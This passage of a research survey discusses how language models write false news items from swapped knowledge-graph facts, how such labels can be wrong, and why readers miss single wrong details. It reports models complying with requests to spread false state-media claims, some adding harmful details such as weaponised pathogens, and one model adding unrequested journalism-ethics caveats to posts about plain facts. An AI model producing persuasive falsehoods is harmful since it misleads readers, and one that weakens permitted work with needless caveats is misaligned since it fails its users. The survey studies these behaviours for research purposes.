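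Williams and colleagues did not state in their requests that the claims were false, so a model could comply without having identified the claim as false. Some of the claims were mild, such as a politician approving a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and do not argue that models should refuse every request in their set. Nayab and colleagues did state in their prompts that the fact was wrong, which makes compliance more striking, but their topics were much less sensitive.

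In the second half of the election study, people judged whether text came from a person or a model, not whether they believed it. Models most often seemed more human than the human writers when the text was a news article. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because news already has a fixed, polished style. If so, the stock phrases in Phi-4's items might not strike readers as artificial.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested something closer to a swapped fact. They collected 440 false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned each into a request for an article. They then replaced the country, city or person in the request with others, taken largely from Wikidata, to produce versions for 195 countries. Llama-3.3-70B mostly complied. In English, its compliance rates ranged from about 65% to 83% for the countries the researchers single out. GPT-4o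 also complied with most of the original requests. The figures for the swapped versions are a less certain measure of false news, because changing the country can make a claim true. For example, one request is for an article about two cases of Marburg virus, which does occur in some countries.

Newer models differ greatly in how often they comply with requests to write up false or doubtful claims. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 models on claims from media linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It asked for social media posts instead of news. It excluded claims that a fact-check had found true, but some of the remaining claims were misleading or impossible to verify rather than false. A response counted as compliant if it repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. The table shows the percentage of compliant responses from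 six of the models.

| Model | Complied | Made the claim more harmful | Weakened the claim | Flagged it as false or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8 | 1.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7 | 62.2 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

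A count of refusals would miss much of how models change a claim. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but in about a third of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. Ministral 14B usually added details that were not in the original. A smaller model from the same family inserted a phrase about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons". Adding a lost edition to a wrong date is a harmless example of the same behavior.

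Part of the caution in the table is general and appears even when the claim is true. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully complied with only 70% of requests for posts about plain facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics. It often added advice about journalism ethics, which the grading model counted as weakening the claim.

Whether a model writes the false item also seems to depend heavily on the topic and setting. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting fabricated claims, with 540 claims for each model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times (2.4%), Claude Opus 5 refused three times (0.6%), and the other eight models never refused. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 5 produced a post only 20.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5 55.8%. The two studies differ in their instructions as well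 as their claims, so the topic may not explain the whole gap. Refusals were common in *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where seven models declined about 68% of direct requests to invent a misleading article and 85% of requests to distort a true one, on subjects such as health, politics and finance.

Wrong dates for novels and television seasons are relatively harmless, so refusals probably removed few items from Nayab and colleagues' collection. Refusals could have a larger effect on a collection about elections or medicine. If a model refuses to write up the most harmful claims but accepts the rest, the collection will contain too few of the falsehoods that matter most, and anyone using it to test readers or detectors would need to know how many are missing.

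## Checking that the item is false and says what was intended

An item meant to be false is useful for testing readers or detectors only if it is false in the way the researchers intended. Nayab and colleagues define falsehood using an "oracle", an imaginary judge that labels every statement correctly. Since no such judge exists, they use the graph instead, counting a statement as real if its triple is in the graph and fake if it is not.

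Under the closed-world assumption, a fact missing from the graph counts as false. This works for an airline timetable, because the airline lists every flight it runs. A passenger who finds no Tuesday flight to Oslo can conclude that there isn't one. Knowledge graphs are less complete, because contributors add facts when they have the time and interest. If a physicist won a minor prize and nobody recorded it, a program that follows the closed-world assumption will treat the claim that the physicist won it as false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact counts as unknown.

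*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in Wikipedia. Its fact-checking test keeps unknown cases separate by using three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. A program also flags possible conflicts between recorded facts, such as two values for a relation that should have one. Only about 74% of the flags were correct. In the other cases the facts did not really conflict, so a value that differs from the recorded one is not necessarily false.

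### Fixing the subject and relation

Nayab and colleagues acknowledge that, with a small graph, some of the statements they label fake might be true. They call the problem "negligible" in their procedure because they keep the subject and relation of a real triple and change only the object. The graph therefore always contains at least one answer for that subject and relation.

This is a good reply for relations that have only one value. If the graph correctly gives someone's birthplace as Vienna, then Paris and Rome are wrong, even if the graph is missing many other facts. But there are exceptions even for these relations, because a person born in Vienna was also born in Austria. If the graph gives Austria as somebody else's birthplace, Austria can be chosen as the false replacement for Vienna, and the supposedly false statement is true.

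The reply is much weaker for relations with several values, such as awards, employers or genres. One recorded award does not show that the list is complete. If an actor has won five awards and the graph contains three, the other two could be selected as false facts if the graph links them to other winners.

This problem is worse in some datasets because true facts were discarded. Su and colleagues kept only one object for each subject and relation, so a person's second employer could be removed from the data and then chosen as the supposedly false replacement for the first. They describe no step that checks replacements against the discarded facts.

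Triples also omit the conditions under which a fact holds. Shen and colleagues found that 36% of Wikidata statements have at least one qualifier, an added detail such as a start or end date. A bare triple about someone's employer does not include dates, so swapping in a former employer may produce a statement that is false now but was true earlier.

Nayab and colleagues also assume that the graph is trustworthy. An error in the graph would make an item labeled "real" false. In Wikidata, more than a quarter of statements have no reference.

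### Editions of The Vicar of Bullhampton

The Trollope example has a problem that a complete graph would not solve. The researchers changed one edition's date from 1988 to 2005 or 1898, so the reply about fixing the subject and relation seems to apply.

But the items do not identify the particular edition that the triple is about. The 2005 item describes the novel as "reissued with a new edition" that year, which is true if any publisher brought out an edition then, and publishers have reissued the novel many times.

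The true date matches that of an Oxford University Press paperback of Trollope's *The vicar of Bullhampton*, which the Japanese library catalogue CiNii dates to 1988 and describes as a reprint. Across its records, the online book catalogue Open Library lists editions from 1870, about 1880, 1978, 1979, 1983, 1993 (Penguin), 2006 (a Nonsuch paperback), 2007 and 2009. Marsh's Library in Dublin has an Oxford edition from 1924.

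None of these editions dates from 1898 or 2005, but that does not prove that no edition appeared in those years. Open Library's list for *The vicar of Bullhampton* has 26 entries, about twice as many as the editions above. The edition closest to 2005, the year in the "false" item, is the Nonsuch paperback, which came out on 28 April 2006, less than four months after that year ended.

An 1898 edition is even harder to rule out, because the dates of Victorian reprints can be uncertain. The catalogue entry for a Chapman and Hall reprint gives the year as "[1880?]". Another Open Library record dates what appears to be the same reprint to 1800, fifteen years before Trollope was born. A library could therefore hold an 1898 printing catalogued under a guessed year.

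The 1898 item is probably false anyway, because of the lost edition that Phi-4 invented to account for the date.

The selection rule can produce a statement that the graph shows to be true. Each edition is a separate subject, and the rule allows any date that the graph attaches to a different subject. If the graph also contains the 1983 edition, 1983 can replace 1988. The model could then write that the novel was reissued in 1983, and the researchers would label this true statement fake. Naming the publisher and series in the item would prevent this, because the date would then apply to only one edition.

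### Why plausible replacements are more often true

A high plausibility score can make a wrong label more likely. Many researchers work on knowledge graph completion, which means predicting true facts that a graph lacks. One useful clue is which objects tend to occur together. If many dramas are also crime films and one drama has no crime label, somebody may have forgotten to add it.

The plausibility score, which measures how much the subjects of two objects overlap, uses the same clue to find falsehoods. Nayab and colleagues introduce the score with a citation to Di Mauro and colleagues' 2024 paper on knowledge graph completion. So the candidate they rank as the best falsehood may be one that a completion program would rank as a likely missing fact.

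Researchers who test completion programs already allow for this. Shen and colleagues, for example, use "filtered" rankings to test whether a program can predict a link. They remove other answers already known to be correct, so that a program doesn't lose marks for ranking another true answer first. The filter cannot remove true answers that nobody has recorded.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that of 1,000 dramas, 500 are also crime films and 10 are also documentaries, and that the graph is missing a tenth of these extra labels.

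- The graph records 450 of the crime films. Among the 550 dramas without a crime label, 50 are really crime films, so a "false" crime label has a 50/550, or 9%, chance of being true.
- The graph records 9 of the documentaries. Among the 991 dramas without a documentary label, one is really a documentary, so a "false" documentary label has about a 0.1% chance of being true.

Crime would have a much higher plausibility score than documentary in this graph. It would also produce about 90 times as many mislabelled items, even though the graph is missing the same share of both labels.

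This leaves Nayab and colleagues with a trade-off. Labels are safest for relations with one value, such as date of birth, but every candidate there scores zero, so the score can't rank them. The score can separate candidates only when subjects have several values, and in those relations a fact missing from the graph is most likely to be true. The researchers could reduce the risk of labelling a true fact false by checking high-scoring replacements against sources outside the graph.

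### When the item makes a different claim

Even if the swapped fact is false, the model may not state it. In the 1993 *House of Cards* item, the model turned the false release date into the date when the season's story begins, and a series released in 2014 can be set in 1993.

The item is probably still false, because the season continues a story set in modern Washington. But a model judge or reader would need to know the setting to reject it. Knowing the exact release date wouldn't help, because nothing in the item contradicts that date.

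The relation's name, "tv.tv_series_season.from", may have caused the confusion, because "from" could refer to the start of the broadcast or of the story. Su and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by writing a sentence template for each relation, such as one stating that a person received an award. The writing model then starts from a sentence instead of a database label. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, also used handwritten templates, and chose 82 relations whose meanings were clear.

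Templates do not remove the problem entirely. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the false claim is that Daniel Rousse, a professor in Montreal, worked for the Technical University of Liberec in the Czech Republic. In the generated text, he took his doctorate and joined some research projects at Liberec, and he works for his real employer, the École de technologie supérieure. The model has replaced the false employer with a false education, which is easier to reconcile with his real job.

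Some items contain invented details, such as the lost edition in the 1898 item. If a reader judges such an item false as a whole, the researchers cannot tell which part the reader disbelieved.

After the reader has judged the item, researchers could ask about the swapped fact on its own and ask which part of the item seemed wrong. They could then count an answer of "fake" as detecting the error only if the reader had doubted the swapped fact.

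### Checks in larger datasets

Nayab and colleagues describe no check that their items state the swapped fact. Su and colleagues filtered their texts in three steps. First, they removed refusals by searching for phrases such as "I apologize". Next, they tested whether each text supported its claim (entailment), using a language model trained to compare texts. Finally, they used a classifier to test whether the texts for the false claims contradicted the text for the true one. The table shows how many texts remained after each step.

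| Step | Texts for true claims | Texts for plain false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 2,863,205 | 2,863,205 |
| Refusals removed | 2,687,972 | 2,601,469 |
| Entailment check | 1,991,218 | 1,878,340 |
| Conflict check | 553,117 | 553,117 |

The entailment check, which tests whether a text clearly states the intended claim, removed 28% of the remaining false texts and 26% of the true ones. Because these rates are close, most of the failures seem to come from the writing model or the checking model in general, with falsehood adding only a little.

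The final drop is harder to interpret because Su and colleagues kept a claim at that stage only if all its texts passed, including two other kinds of false text, one set in the future and one about a different person with the same name. They used the 553,117 complete sets for multiple-choice questions. Their larger collection of 7,453,853 texts includes everything that passed the entailment check, so much of it did not have to pass the conflict check.

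In a manual check of 200 examples, the conflict classifier was more than 95% accurate. Five volunteers then assessed 200 examples for both entailment and conflict, and found only one ambiguous case, the text about Rousse. These results are encouraging, but neither entailment nor conflict shows that a claim is false in the real world. For example, the dataset treats Anne Hathaway winning a Hugo Award as conflicting with her winning an Emmy, though one person can win both.

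Peng and colleagues used similar checks for MisBench, a collection of more than 10 million texts, most of them based on Wikidata facts. They began with 765,583 single-fact claims, and 434,028 remained after the entailment check, a loss of 43%. This loss is larger partly because one failed text could remove a whole claim. A further check required each text to be similar enough in meaning to its question, which reduced the total to 347,892. Similarity shows that a text is on the right subject, but true and false texts about the same subject can both be very similar to the question.

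In Peng and colleagues' table of processing steps, a language model rewrites the texts in six styles after the automatic checks, although their overview puts quality control last. If the table is right, the automatic checks would have missed any changes of meaning introduced by the rewriting.

Peng and colleagues also asked three annotators with expertise in language processing to score 500 sets of texts on two scales:

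- **Entailment:** 0 if the text does not support the false claim, 1 if it supports it partly or with gaps, and 2 if it supports it fully.
- **Conflict:** 0 if the text does not contradict the correct evidence, 1 if the contradiction is partial or unclear, and 2 if it is direct and obvious.

Peng and colleagues report "agreement rates" of 95.8% to 97.2% for entailment and 91.8% to 95.0% for conflict. These may not be the share of texts that passed, because annotators can also agree that a text is poor, and they do not report how many texts received each score.

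The two scales are still useful for examining the four false items that Nayab and colleagues print. The scores below come from a strict reading, and other readers might score the 1993 item differently.

| False item | Supports the swapped fact | Contradicts the true fact |
|---|---|---|
| *The Vicar of Bullhampton*, 2005 | 2 | 0 |
| *The Vicar of Bullhampton*, 1898 | 2 | 0 |
| *House of Cards*, 1993 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
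| *House of Cards*, 2008 | 2 | 2 |

Only the 2008 item clearly passes both checks. The Trollope items state the new dates, but they may not be false, because a novel can have editions in 1898, 1988 and 2005. Four items chosen as illustrations cannot show how common these problems are among all 14,450, but they are a good reason to check a random sample.

### How wrong labels change the results

Suppose a model judge flags 60% of false items and 20% of true items as fake. A researcher gives it 1,000 items labelled false, but 100 of them are true. The judge flags 540 of the 900 false items and 20 of the 100 true ones, or 560 in total. Its measured detection rate is therefore 56% instead of 60%.

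The same calculation works for any error rate. If e is the share of "false" items that are true, d is the share of real falsehoods that the judge flags, and f is the share of true items that it flags, then:

measured detection = (1 − e) × d + e × f = d − e × (d − f)

Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of good judges the most. If 10% of the items labelled false were actually true, a perfect judge would seem to miss one falsehood in ten, while a judge that guesses at random would score the same as before. The errors distort readers' results in the same way, because someone who correctly believes a mislabelled item appears to have been fooled.

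Wrong labels can also create a spurious difference in detection rates between groups of items. In the film example, 9% of the high-plausibility items and 0.1% of the low-plausibility ones were true. A judge with the same abilities as before would appear to detect 56.4% of the first group and 60.0% of the second. A researcher might conclude that plausible falsehoods are harder to catch, even though the judge was equally good at catching the items that were actually false in both groups.

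Errors in the true items add to the problem. If 10% of the true items contain a false detail that the judge treats like any other falsehood, the judge will flag 24% of them instead of 20%. The measured gap between false and true items then falls from 40 percentage points to 32.

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how many of Nayab and colleagues' labels are wrong. They also depend on the judge treating a mislabelled item like any other item of its real kind, which it may not do if mislabelled items are unusually strange or obscure.

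Measuring the error rate by checking 300 randomly chosen items labeled false would not take long. If all 300 were false, the share of wrong labels would very probably be below about 1%. High- and low-plausibility items would need separate samples. The checker would have to consult sources outside the graph, and an automatic search might not be enough. Shen and colleagues estimate that their program missed 24% of the facts it should have matched to Wikipedia, most often because the article worded the fact differently.

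## Why readers overlook one wrong detail

Readers can miss a swapped fact because they fail to use what they know or because they don't know the correct fact. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of Italy, for example, knows enough to reject the claim. A reader told that a publisher reissued *The Vicar of Bullhampton* in 2005 almost certainly doesn't know when its editions came out, so careful reading won't help them reject the date. Psychologists have studied the failure to use knowledge for more than forty years, mostly with trivia questions and short stories. Many of Nayab and colleagues' items probably involve facts that readers don't know.

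### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though many of them know that the man in the Bible story was Noah. This is called the Moses illusion, and Erickson and Mattson demonstrated it in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), a review of this research, reports that their participants were told some questions might be unanswerable, but still answered as if the wrong detail were correct 52.3% of the time across four such questions.

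In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, and asked participants whether each was true or false. Illusory answers fell to 26.5%, so participants still missed about a quarter of the errors even with the wrong name first. Because the experiment changed both the name's position and the task, it doesn't show which change helped.

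Readers overlook a wrong name only if it resembles the right one. They may accept Moses on the Ark because he, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible, but hardly anyone accepts Nixon. Names that sound alike also make the error harder to notice.

The usual explanation is partial matching. A reader compares a sentence with what they remember and accepts it once enough of it fits. The animals, the pairs and the Ark all fit the story of Noah, and Moses is close enough that the reader never checks the name separately. This is usually a sensible way to read or listen. Everyday speech is full of small errors, as Marsh and Yang point out in *Believing Things That Are not True*, and stopping at each one would make conversation very slow.

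Under partial matching, readers can easily miss a swapped fact because everything else in the item can be true. But they are most likely to miss a substitute they remember as similar to the original, and the plausibility score doesn't measure that similarity.

People who answer "two" probably miss the error, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question they think was meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit asked some participants to answer literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people normally noticed the mistakes, ignoring them should have taken an extra step. But the participants told to ignore mistakes found the task easier, judging by their errors and response times.

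Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the same idea by including "This question can't be answered in this form" as an answer option for every question. Their 200 American participants still chose the illusory answer to 52.6% of the altered questions. They then asked participants directly for each missing fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. When they counted only the questions for which a participant knew the fact, the average rate of illusory answers fell from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explained very few of those answers.

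In two experiments, some students were also paid to be careful. The best-paid group earned 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, with up to €12 available on top of a flat €4. This group gave an average of 7.8 illusory answers to 20 altered questions, compared with 8.9 in the group paid only the flat amount. Students who could win or lose money skipped more questions but did not give more correct answers overall. The money seems to have made them more cautious but not much better at spotting errors.

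### Doubt without detection

People who fall for the illusion may still sense that something is wrong. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) tested this by asking 100 Americans to answer each question twice. Participants first memorised the positions of four crosses in a grid. They then had five seconds to answer a multiple-choice question while remembering the pattern, which was meant to leave little time or attention for deliberate checking. After rating their confidence and recalling the pattern, they answered the same question again with no time limit.

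Half of the 20 questions contained a wrong word. Participants handled 20.4% of these correctly when hurried and 35.9% when they could take their time. They got 89.1% of the unaltered questions right in the hurried round, so they were not simply guessing.

More time helped, but some readers noticed the wrong word almost at once, and many others missed it even after a second look. Among participants who gave at least one correct final answer to an altered question, an average of 46.1% of those correct answers had already been right in the hurried round. This fell to 28.1% in a second experiment with a four-second limit and a harder pattern to memorise.

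A third experiment, with 200 people, varied how closely the wrong word resembled the right one. For the Ark question, the close substitute was Moses and the more distant one was Goliath. This time, participants answered different questions in the hurried and unhurried rounds. The table shows the percentage of altered questions they handled correctly.

| Wrong word | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
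| Close substitute | 13.5 | 30.1 |
| More distant substitute | 28.9 | 47.2 |

Choosing a more distant word helped about as much as removing the time pressure. But even with both changes, participants failed on more than half of the altered questions.

In the first experiment, hurried participants were 72.1% confident on average when they got an altered question wrong, compared with 90.3% when they got an unaltered question right. The other two experiments produced similar gaps. Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct idea, Noah, becomes active in memory even when people answer "two". But people who fell for a question may have known the subject less well and would have been less sure anyway. The researchers chose facts that most people know, but did not check what each participant knew.

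Reading times give some independent support for the first explanation. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) reports that Williams and colleagues placed similar errors in stories and found that the errors disrupted reading even when readers did not detect them.

When researchers test false news on readers, a participant who has to choose between "real" and "fake" may choose "real" despite some doubt, and only a confidence rating would reveal that doubt. However, participants who were wrong were still fairly confident, so their doubt should not be taken to mean that they had detected the false news.

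### False details in later answers

Someone who answers "two" may have overlooked the name rather than come to believe that Moses built the Ark. Researchers need to test people again later to find out whether a missed error has lasting effects.

Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues have tested readers with short stories that contain false details about the world. In a 2013 experiment by Fazio and colleagues, participants first answered simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, they read stories that got some of these facts wrong in plausible ways, and then answered the questions again. Abendroth and Richter (2026) report in their review, *More than true or false*, that participants repeated errors from the stories even when they had known the right answer two weeks earlier. Psychologists call this failure to use existing knowledge "knowledge neglect."

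*Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) also describes the effect as robust, even for well-known facts. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found a similar effect with trivia questions, where people who missed an error in a question were more likely to use that error when answering general knowledge questions later.

The last finding exposes a problem with how researchers usually check knowledge. They often ask about the true fact after the experiment and exclude anyone who gets it wrong. But some of those people may have known the fact until the altered question misled them. Excluding them removes some of the clearest cases of the illusion, so Bottoms and colleagues argue that typical analyses underestimate it. A study of false news items could avoid this by testing knowledge well before participants read the items.

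Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning students to expect errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories they read. Giving warned students easier texts did not help either. Students relied on the stories less when they had to look for an error after every sentence. Even then, they later repeated about 5% of the errors they had identified while reading, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013).

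In a 2014 study by Hinze and colleagues, readers tended to rely on false information when they judged it plausible, and much less when they judged it implausible. But Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) note in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* that readers take in even obvious inaccuracies and sometimes rely on them in later tasks.

These experiments show that false details can influence later answers, but they are weaker evidence that readers believe those details. Someone who has recently read "Atlantic" in a story may name it as the largest ocean because it comes to mind first, then correct themselves if challenged. The texts were also fiction, and readers may not expect every detail in a story to be accurate.

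### Error frequency, expertise and source

Bottoms and colleagues found that people caught more errors when errors were more common. In the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach and by Beucler and colleagues, the researchers altered half of the questions and told participants that some could not be answered. News readers usually get no such warning and probably expect far fewer errors, so they may miss more.

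Experts notice more errors in their own field, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, though they were actually looking for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. They still missed some when the researchers bolded and underlined the wrong words, so skipping those words can't be the only reason. An expert reviewer may therefore miss a swapped fact.

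A source's expertise does not always make a false statement more believable. Wertgen and Richter wrote short stories in which a character with high or low expertise made either a clearly true statement or a clearly false one, such as that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean. Readers found the false statements less plausible when they came from the expert, and slowed down more when reading them. The character's expertise may have made the errors more surprising.

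Foy, LoCasto and colleagues (2017), in *Would a madman have been so wise as this?*, found nearly the opposite for claims that were unlikely but possible. In one story, a guest at a party says there are wolves in the yard. People read the claim faster when the guest was sober than when he was on drugs, which suggests they found it easier to accept. Wertgen and Richter also varied the speaker's expertise, whereas Foy and colleagues varied the speaker's trustworthiness. But the difference in the claims may matter more, because a reader can reject the Atlantic claim from memory but has to rely on the guest to know what is in the yard.

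Foy and colleagues also argue that readers tend to accept highly plausible statements whatever the source. If so, the outlet's name may have little effect on whether readers believe a routine claim, such as a wrong publication date, but more effect when the claim is strange, such as the discovery of a lost edition.

Readers also tend to forget where they learned something. Marsh and Yang describe a wartime study in which a propaganda film affected American soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. The usual explanation is that people forget the source faster than the message. A reader who distrusts a website today may remember its claim later without remembering why they doubted it.

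### Readers who never knew the fact

Few readers have the correct date of an edition of *The Vicar of Bullhampton* in memory, so partial matching can't explain why someone accepts a wrong one. They can judge the item only by its tone, its format and the surrounding details, most of which are true.

In *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, Ford and Nadarevic (2025) tested how people remember claims of this kind. They chose statements about countries, which few people could confirm or reject. Some sounded plausible, such as the false claim that Dubai has the most skyscrapers of any city. Others sounded implausible, such as the true claim that people in France can marry a dead person. The 328 participants saw each statement followed by "true", "false" or a question mark. After a short break, they had to say which statements they had seen and which label each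 one had.

The researchers used a statistical model to separate what people remembered from what they guessed. When participants recognised a statement but had to guess whether it had been labelled "true" or "false", they guessed "true" 54% of the time for plausible statements and 29% for implausible ones. When they did not recognise the statement and only guessed that they had seen it, the figures were 65% and 36%. Each label had appeared on equal numbers of plausible and implausible statements, so the labels gave participants no reason to guess differently for the two kinds.

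The difference is large given how mildly the statements differed in plausibility. On a scale from 0 to 10, other people had rated the plausible statements 7.1 on average and the implausible ones 4.1. But Ford and Nadarevic measured how people guessed a label they had forgotten, which may differ from what someone believes when first reading a news item.

Their results also bear on an old dispute about whether people at first believe everything they read. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that they do, and that rejecting a claim is a second step that distraction can prevent. In an experiment that Marsh and Yang describe, participants acted as judges and read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Those who did another task at the same time recommended longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse.

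In Ford and Nadarevic's experiment, people guessed "false" for most implausible statements. If they accepted claims by default, they should mostly have guessed "true" even for those. People seem to fall back on how plausible a claim sounds, which is a problem when someone has chosen the falsehood for its plausibility.

Participants remembered the label "false" on a plausible statement about as well as they remembered "true", at least over a delay of a few minutes, which is somewhat encouraging for corrections.

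When people lack the facts, their opinions can also affect their judgement. Abendroth and Richter showed people in Germany true and false claims about scientific controversies, such as the false claim that German biomass could already meet all of the country's fuel demand. Participants made more errors on false claims that agreed with their views, and still did so in a later experiment that took their knowledge of each claim into account. Few people have opinions about when a Trollope novel was reprinted, so this effect should be small for many of Nayab and colleagues' items. It could be much larger for items about elections or medicine.

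It is reasonable for readers to accept an unfamiliar but ordinary date. People generally assume that others are telling the truth, and they would learn very little if they rejected everything they could not confirm. A reader who knows nothing about the novel should find 2005 about as believable as the true date, 1988. Their discernment, meaning how much more they believe true items than false ones, would then be close to zero. To judge whether the 2005 item was especially deceptive, researchers would need to compare how many people believed it with how many believed the paired true item.

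### Confident wording and true background

Nayab and colleagues told their models to sound confident and express no doubt. This ought to make the items more convincing, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Speckmann and Unkelbach, Beucler and colleagues, and Ford and Nadarevic all worded their statements without hedges, so their results can't show what difference hedging would have made.

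The nearest evidence concerns fluency, or how easily people can process a statement. Marsh and Yang review experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the print was easy to read, and sayings as more accurate when they rhymed. Listeners are also less likely to believe speakers who say "uh" and "um". Language models write smoothly, so readers might be more likely to believe their news items.

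However, a hedge differs from poor fluency, because a phrase like "according to unconfirmed reports" is easy to read. If it lowers readers' confidence, it does so by showing that the writer is unsure. The "uh" and "um" result is more similar to hedging, because hesitation can also suggest uncertainty, but it concerns speech.

A simple, direct test would compare how many people believe the same false item with and without a hedge. It should also include the paired true item, because a hedge might reduce belief in true and false items equally, making readers more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

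There is better evidence that related background makes a claim more believable. In one experiment that Marsh and Yang describe, people rated claims as truer after reading a related paragraph. In another, people were more likely to accept that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a photograph of macadamia nuts, but not when they saw an unrelated photograph. The photograph of the nuts gave no evidence about peaches, but it may have made the sentence easier to process.

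The description of the novel in Phi-4's false items could work in the same way. The correct author and period are not evidence of when an edition came out, but they might make the date easier to accept. Readers who recognise these details may also reasonably conclude that the writer knows the subject.

### From trivia questions to news items

Error rates from trivia experiments should not be applied directly to news. The Ark question asks for a number, which draws attention away from the name. In a three-sentence item about a new edition, the date may be part of the main claim, so a reader who knows the true date might notice the error more often. Erickson and Mattson's true-or-false statements are probably more like such an item than their questions are. A longer article that mentions a wrong date in passing would be more like the Ark question.

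The errors also differ in kind, because Beucler and colleagues altered names, places, holidays and similar words, but never a year. Moses resembles Noah in many ways, while one year resembles another mainly by being close to it. A reader who knows that the second season of *House of Cards* came out in 2014 might overlook 2013, but 1993 should be much easier to catch.

The Moses illusion also requires people to know the fact, so the researchers chose questions about facts most people know. In an earlier test, about 83% of people, on average, knew the fact behind each of Beucler and colleagues' 20 questions. Far fewer would know the release date of a television season or the year of a reprint. Ford and Nadarevic's unfamiliar statements are therefore a better guide than the Ark question to most of Nayab and colleagues' printed examples, even though the statements were single sentences instead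 of news.

News readers can also look things up, which Speckmann and Unkelbach asked their online participants not to do. But people usually check a claim only if they doubt it, and the small loss of confidence that Beucler and colleagues found may not be enough to make anyone search for the date of a reprint.

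## What experiments with readers have found

Nayab and colleagues present their Trollope and *House of Cards* examples to show that their items "can effectively mislead human readers", but they did not test the items on readers. They also predicted, again without testing people, that readers would recognise low-plausibility falsehoods more easily and that these falsehoods could do more harm to anyone who trusted them.

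The evidence about readers therefore comes from other machine-written texts, such as war news, social media posts and propaganda articles. None of these was generated from a knowledge-graph triple, and the models that wrote them are now old.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers have measured who readers think wrote a news item, whether they judge it true, whether it changes their minds about its subject, and whether they decide to share it. The results don't always agree.

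Of these tasks, guessing whether a person or a machine wrote an item is the least relevant to whether readers believe a swapped fact. A reader could correctly guess that a machine wrote the item about the 2005 edition and still believe the date. In Nayab and colleagues' collection, a correct guess wouldn't help readers tell false items from true ones, because a model wrote both.

A reader can be persuaded by an item without judging it true. For example, someone who was sure that a claim was false and is now undecided has changed their view. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of experiments published up to October 2025, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. It excludes studies that only test whether people can recognise machine-written text.

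Sharing depends partly on belief, but also on whether a story is interesting and whether the person shares news at all.

In one experiment, the results for belief and sharing differed from those for how widely people thought a claim was accepted. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) took false posts from two American campaigns, one about a stolen election and one about the COVID-19 pandemic. They had ChatGPT reword the posts to produce many versions of the same message. Some of their 1,200 participants read the reworded posts, some read identical copies of a post, and a control group read other material.

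People who read the reworded posts gave higher estimates of public agreement with the campaign's main claim than the control group did. But they were not significantly more likely than the control group to believe the claim themselves, and they were about as willing to share one of the posts. People who read identical copies were less willing to share than the control group. Whether the reworded posts appear effective therefore depends on whether a study measures perceived agreement or belief.

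Like Nayab and colleagues' items, these posts are short and machine-written. But participants saw several versions of a political claim that many of them already knew and rejected. Average belief in the exact claims was only 2.48 on a six-point scale. A reader would normally see an item about a reprinted novel once and have no prior opinion about it.

### Discernment and general scepticism

Even when researchers measure belief, a low level of belief in false items doesn't show that readers can recognise them. Some readers doubt everything. Discernment separates the two by comparing belief in true and false items:

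discernment = belief in true items − belief in false items

General scepticism is a tendency to disbelieve items whether or not they are true. Suppose a group of readers believes 80% of true items and 50% of false ones, so their discernment is 30 percentage points. After a warning about fake news, they believe 60% of the true items and 30% of the false ones. Their discernment is still 30 points, because belief in both kinds of item fell by 20 points. An experiment that used only false items would make the warning look successful.

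The same comparison helps interpret a high rate of belief in false items. If readers believe 60% of the false items a model writes and 60% of its true ones, they can't tell the two apart, but the false items are no more convincing than the true ones.

### War news in 27 European countries

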